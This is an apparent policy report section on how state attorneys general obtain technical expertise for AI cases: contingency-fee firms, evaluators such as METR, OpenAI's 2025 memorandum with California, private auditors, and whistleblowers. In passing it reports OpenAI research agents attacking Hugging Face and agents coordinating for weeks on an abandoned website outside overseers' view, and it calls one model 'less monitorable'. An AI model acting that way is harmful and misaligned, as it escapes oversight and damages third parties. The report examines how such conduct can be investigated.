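Arizona, Texas and New Mexico all hired private law firms for their large technology cases. Under a contingency-fee contract, the firm typically pays the costs of the case, including the experts, and takes a share of whatever the state wins, so the state owes no fee if it wins nothing. The firm may know little about AI, but it can afford to hire experts who understand it, and it may have fought the same company before.

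Some states limit the share. Arizona's scale allows up to 25% of the first $10 million, then 20%, 15% and 10% of the next three bands of $5 million, and 5% of anything above $25 million. On the $85 million from Google, the maximum fee would be:

$2.5m + $1m + $0.75m + $0.5m + $3m = $7.75 million

That is close to the $8.5 million or so that the outside firms received in fees and costs together.

Businesses object that a public prosecutor should be impartial, but a law firm on contingency profits from a larger penalty. They also point to firms that donate to the campaigns of attorneys general, and to the 1990s tobacco cases, in which the lawyers for Texas alone won $3.3 billion in fees. A former Texas attorney general later went to prison for fraudulently trying to steer some of those fees to a friend.

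The usual reply is that government lawyers stay in charge. California's Supreme Court accepted this in 2010, in the suit over lead paint, and allowed contingency fees on condition that public lawyers control the case, decide whether to settle and let the defendant contact them directly. In 2018 a federal appeals court also rejected a constitutional challenge to contingency fees in a suit for penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law. Supporters add that without outside firms, a small state could not sue a company of Google's size.

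These answers deal with control better than with incentives. A firm on contingency earns nothing from a court order that makes a developer test its models properly, and Arizona's settlement with Google brought in money but no product changes. Contingency fees also don't suit SB 53, because 25% of the maximum penalty for one violation is $250,000, less than the five experts above would cost. Private firms are therefore more likely to help with suits that count violations by consumer, such as New Mexico's against Meta.

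### Universities and independent evaluators

Professors already testify for states. Colin Gray of Purdue testified for Arizona, but under his own contract rather than an arrangement between the state and the university. A university laboratory could do more by testing a released model for a few thousand dollars, publishing its method and repeating the work on the next version, much as the West Virginia engineers did with diesel cars. But academics choose their own subjects, publish slowly and can't examine a model that the developer hasn't released.

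The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets access to unreleased models by agreement with developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted that its predecessor worked the same way. An attorney general can cite what the center publishes, but probably can't make its staff explain it. Federal agencies have rules that let them refuse to provide employees as witnesses in lawsuits they aren't party to, and a state court generally can't overrule a refusal. An administration trying to stop states from regulating AI has little reason to volunteer its staff.

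METR is a private organization, so a state can subpoena its records and ask its researchers what they saw. Courts are more reluctant to force someone to give an expert opinion. METR could agree to work for a state, but it relies on developers for access, and a developer might stop cooperating with an evaluator that had testified against it.

The outside review of the Hugging Face attack shows that what experts can find depends on who sets the terms of their access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the agents' activity and limited their access in other ways, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on September 9, 2026, citing The New York Times. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks, according to Blumenthal (2026). METR and Redwood's report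 could therefore be accurate about the week they examined but miss most of what happened.

A developer can also offer such a report in place of its records. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI about the incidents, the company referred him to assessments by METR and Redwood, among other material. He replied that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. An attorney general could avoid both problems by subpoenaing the logs and then paying an evaluator to read them, so that the state, not the developer, decides which weeks to cover. No attorney general appears to have a standing agreement for this with METR, Redwood, the federal center, the UK institute or any university.

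### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

The closest thing to a formal arrangement came from charity law. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a non-profit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company that the non-profit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

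Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The document mentions no technical adviser. California's agreement with OpenAI refers to advisers to its attorney general, Rob Bonta, without naming them. Bankers and lawyers were a sensible choice for most of the work, because the states had to decide whether the charity was getting a fair share of the business and would keep control of it.

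After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, and neither state objected to the revised plan. The main terms on safety and oversight are in a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the company on October 27, 2025.

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the non-profit, oversees safety in model development and deployment, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds allow it | Its members are OpenAI's own directors |
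| Changes to the committee | Advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to its authority | No duty to report what the committee decides |
| Meetings | Senior managers available every quarter, and a committee of the non-profit's board twice a year | No stated right to inspect tests or logs |
| 21 days' notice | Before the non-profit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of California | Covers no safety event |
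| Outside experts | OpenAI repays the state's reasonable costs | Only for reviewing the transactions that need 21 days' notice |

The last row is the most relevant here. OpenAI promised to pay for California's experts, which SB 53 does not require, but the state can use the money only to study a merger, not a safety test. In giving its consent, the state relied "expressly and solely" on information from OpenAI and its advisers. If that information left out a material fact, the state can argue that its consent no longer holds.

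Jennings and Bonta thus left the technical judgement to a committee inside the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so the committee has expertise that neither attorney general's office had. He may not sit on the for-profit company's board, though he can attend its meetings and see its papers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the non-profit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

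There is little public evidence of how anyone has used these powers. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that Jennings's office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's. On that schedule, two rounds of meetings should have taken place before OpenAI's staff first noticed misaligned agents in late May 2026. Neither office appears to have published what it asked or learned. In September, Blumenthal still had to ask OpenAI when the safety committee had heard about the breaches. OpenAI would struggle to argue that research models were outside the committee's remit, because the memorandum covers development as well as deployment.

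*OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the agreement's first year, acknowledges that OpenAI met the requirement to add a director who serves only the non-profit. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. However, nine of the non-profit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The review also argues that OpenAI has neglected a duty to give the safety committee proper staff and resources. The memorandum contains no such duty, although it does let the non-profit call on the company's employees and research if it reasonably needs them. An attorney general who wanted the committee to have its own testers would have had to add that requirement to the memorandum.

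Both states have since turned to their ordinary powers. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks later, Bonta sued under consumer and nuisance law. The memorandum lets either side take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, but neither appears to have done so.

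### Licensed private auditors

Another proposal is to have private specialists check developers continuously, with government checking the specialists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a version in which government authorises several competing private bodies and developers may choose to join one. If the body certifies that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer is protected from tort suits (private claims for injury or damage) over customers' misuse of its models.

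Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas competing private bodies can try different standards and methods. They could also pay salaries that a state can't, and pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Ball wants oversight to cover the whole firm, including models it uses only internally. That would include the research model that attacked Hugging Face, which most of SB 53's duties did not cover.

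The main worry is that the auditor depends on the company it audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid competing agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they work only if the government can recognise a lax auditor. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the attorney general choose the private bodies. Assessing these bodies is easier than judging a safety test, but an office that can't do the latter would still have needed some expertise to choose well. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

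A voluntary system may also miss the developers that most need checking. Protecting developers from tort suits can also leave public enforcers with less evidence, because they use what private plaintiffs uncover. Florida took many of its chat logs from families' lawsuits against OpenAI. Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not block a claim by Hugging Face, but it might block one by the victims of a shooting that a user planned with ChatGPT.

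Ball would leave consumer-protection law in place, so an attorney general could still sue a certified developer for a false statement. The certificate would probably make that suit harder to win in California, because it would help the developer use SB 53's good-faith exception. The certificate would help the state only if the auditor had to keep its working papers, including a record of which claims it tested, and hand them over on request.

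As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have a working system of licensed AI auditors. Lawmakers cut audits from California's SB 53, but OpenAI itself asked the state to add independent audits after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A federal bill from Blumenthal would make them compulsory. By contrast, Duball reported in October that companies were starting work on a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump.

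### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

An insider can tell an enforcer that a particular record exists, which no outside expert can do. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave federal regulators and the press thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. A group of attorneys general opened an investigation within weeks, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. The states still had to obtain the company's files themselves, but they knew which studies to ask for.

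The Theranos case is closer to a dispute about AI evaluations, because insiders at the blood-testing company questioned whether a test worked. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories in 2015, and its inspectors found serious failings. Arizona's attorney general, a generalist enforcer with no laboratory, then obtained $4.65 million in refunds for customers in 2017. If a frontier AI employee went to a state today, there would be no equivalent inspectorate to confirm their account.

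Warnings without details are much less useful to investigators, who need to know which records to subpoena. A date, a file name or the number of a failed test run is enough to start with. Platformer criticised the 2024 open letter because its signatories called the company reckless but offered few specifics.

States can also seek out insiders. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, issued on August 20, 2026, demands the identity of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The demand grew out of an August 3 letter in which 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. Compliance would give Alabama an excellent list of people to interview, but it would also require the company to compile a list of its own critics, some of whom may have spoken up expecting their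 names to stay confidential. Alabama could have asked for the written concerns first, then privately approached the people who raised them.

A 2016 federal statute protects insiders from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This covers disclosures to a state attorney general, but not to a newspaper or a non-profit evaluator. Insiders who report consumer deception are also rarely paid for it, whereas the federal Securities and Exchange Commission gives successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. An AI researcher who risks a salary and shares worth millions therefore has little financial reason to contact a state attorney general.

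### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the Journal that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

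The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can be monitored and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

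OpenAI replied on October 9 that the three had broken clear policies and committed a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break the rules by sending it a prohibited file, and a company can enforce a rule only against its critics. The useful evidence is the policy in force at the time, Korbak's messages to METR, OpenAI's instructions about what METR could see, and how the company treated other employees who shared similar material. METR holds one side of the correspondence, so OpenAI would not be the only source.

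Even if the researchers are right, they may have had little legal protection. SB 53 and the trade-secret law protect reports to public authorities, and METR is not one. The 15 attorneys general likewise asked only to protect "protected" whistleblowing. An employee who thinks a safety claim is false is therefore legally safer telling a state attorney general than telling METR, although METR would understand the problem much faster.

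The three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, enforcers will lose information too. Blumenthal's September letter cites a post by Korbak as the source for saying that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable", though nothing public links that post to the dismissal. The researchers are now easier for enforcers to reach. Bonta's office can question them under oath about what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack, and they could both describe and explain the technical records. OpenAI would argue that their grievance makes them unreliable witnesses, so the state would want documents to support their testimony.
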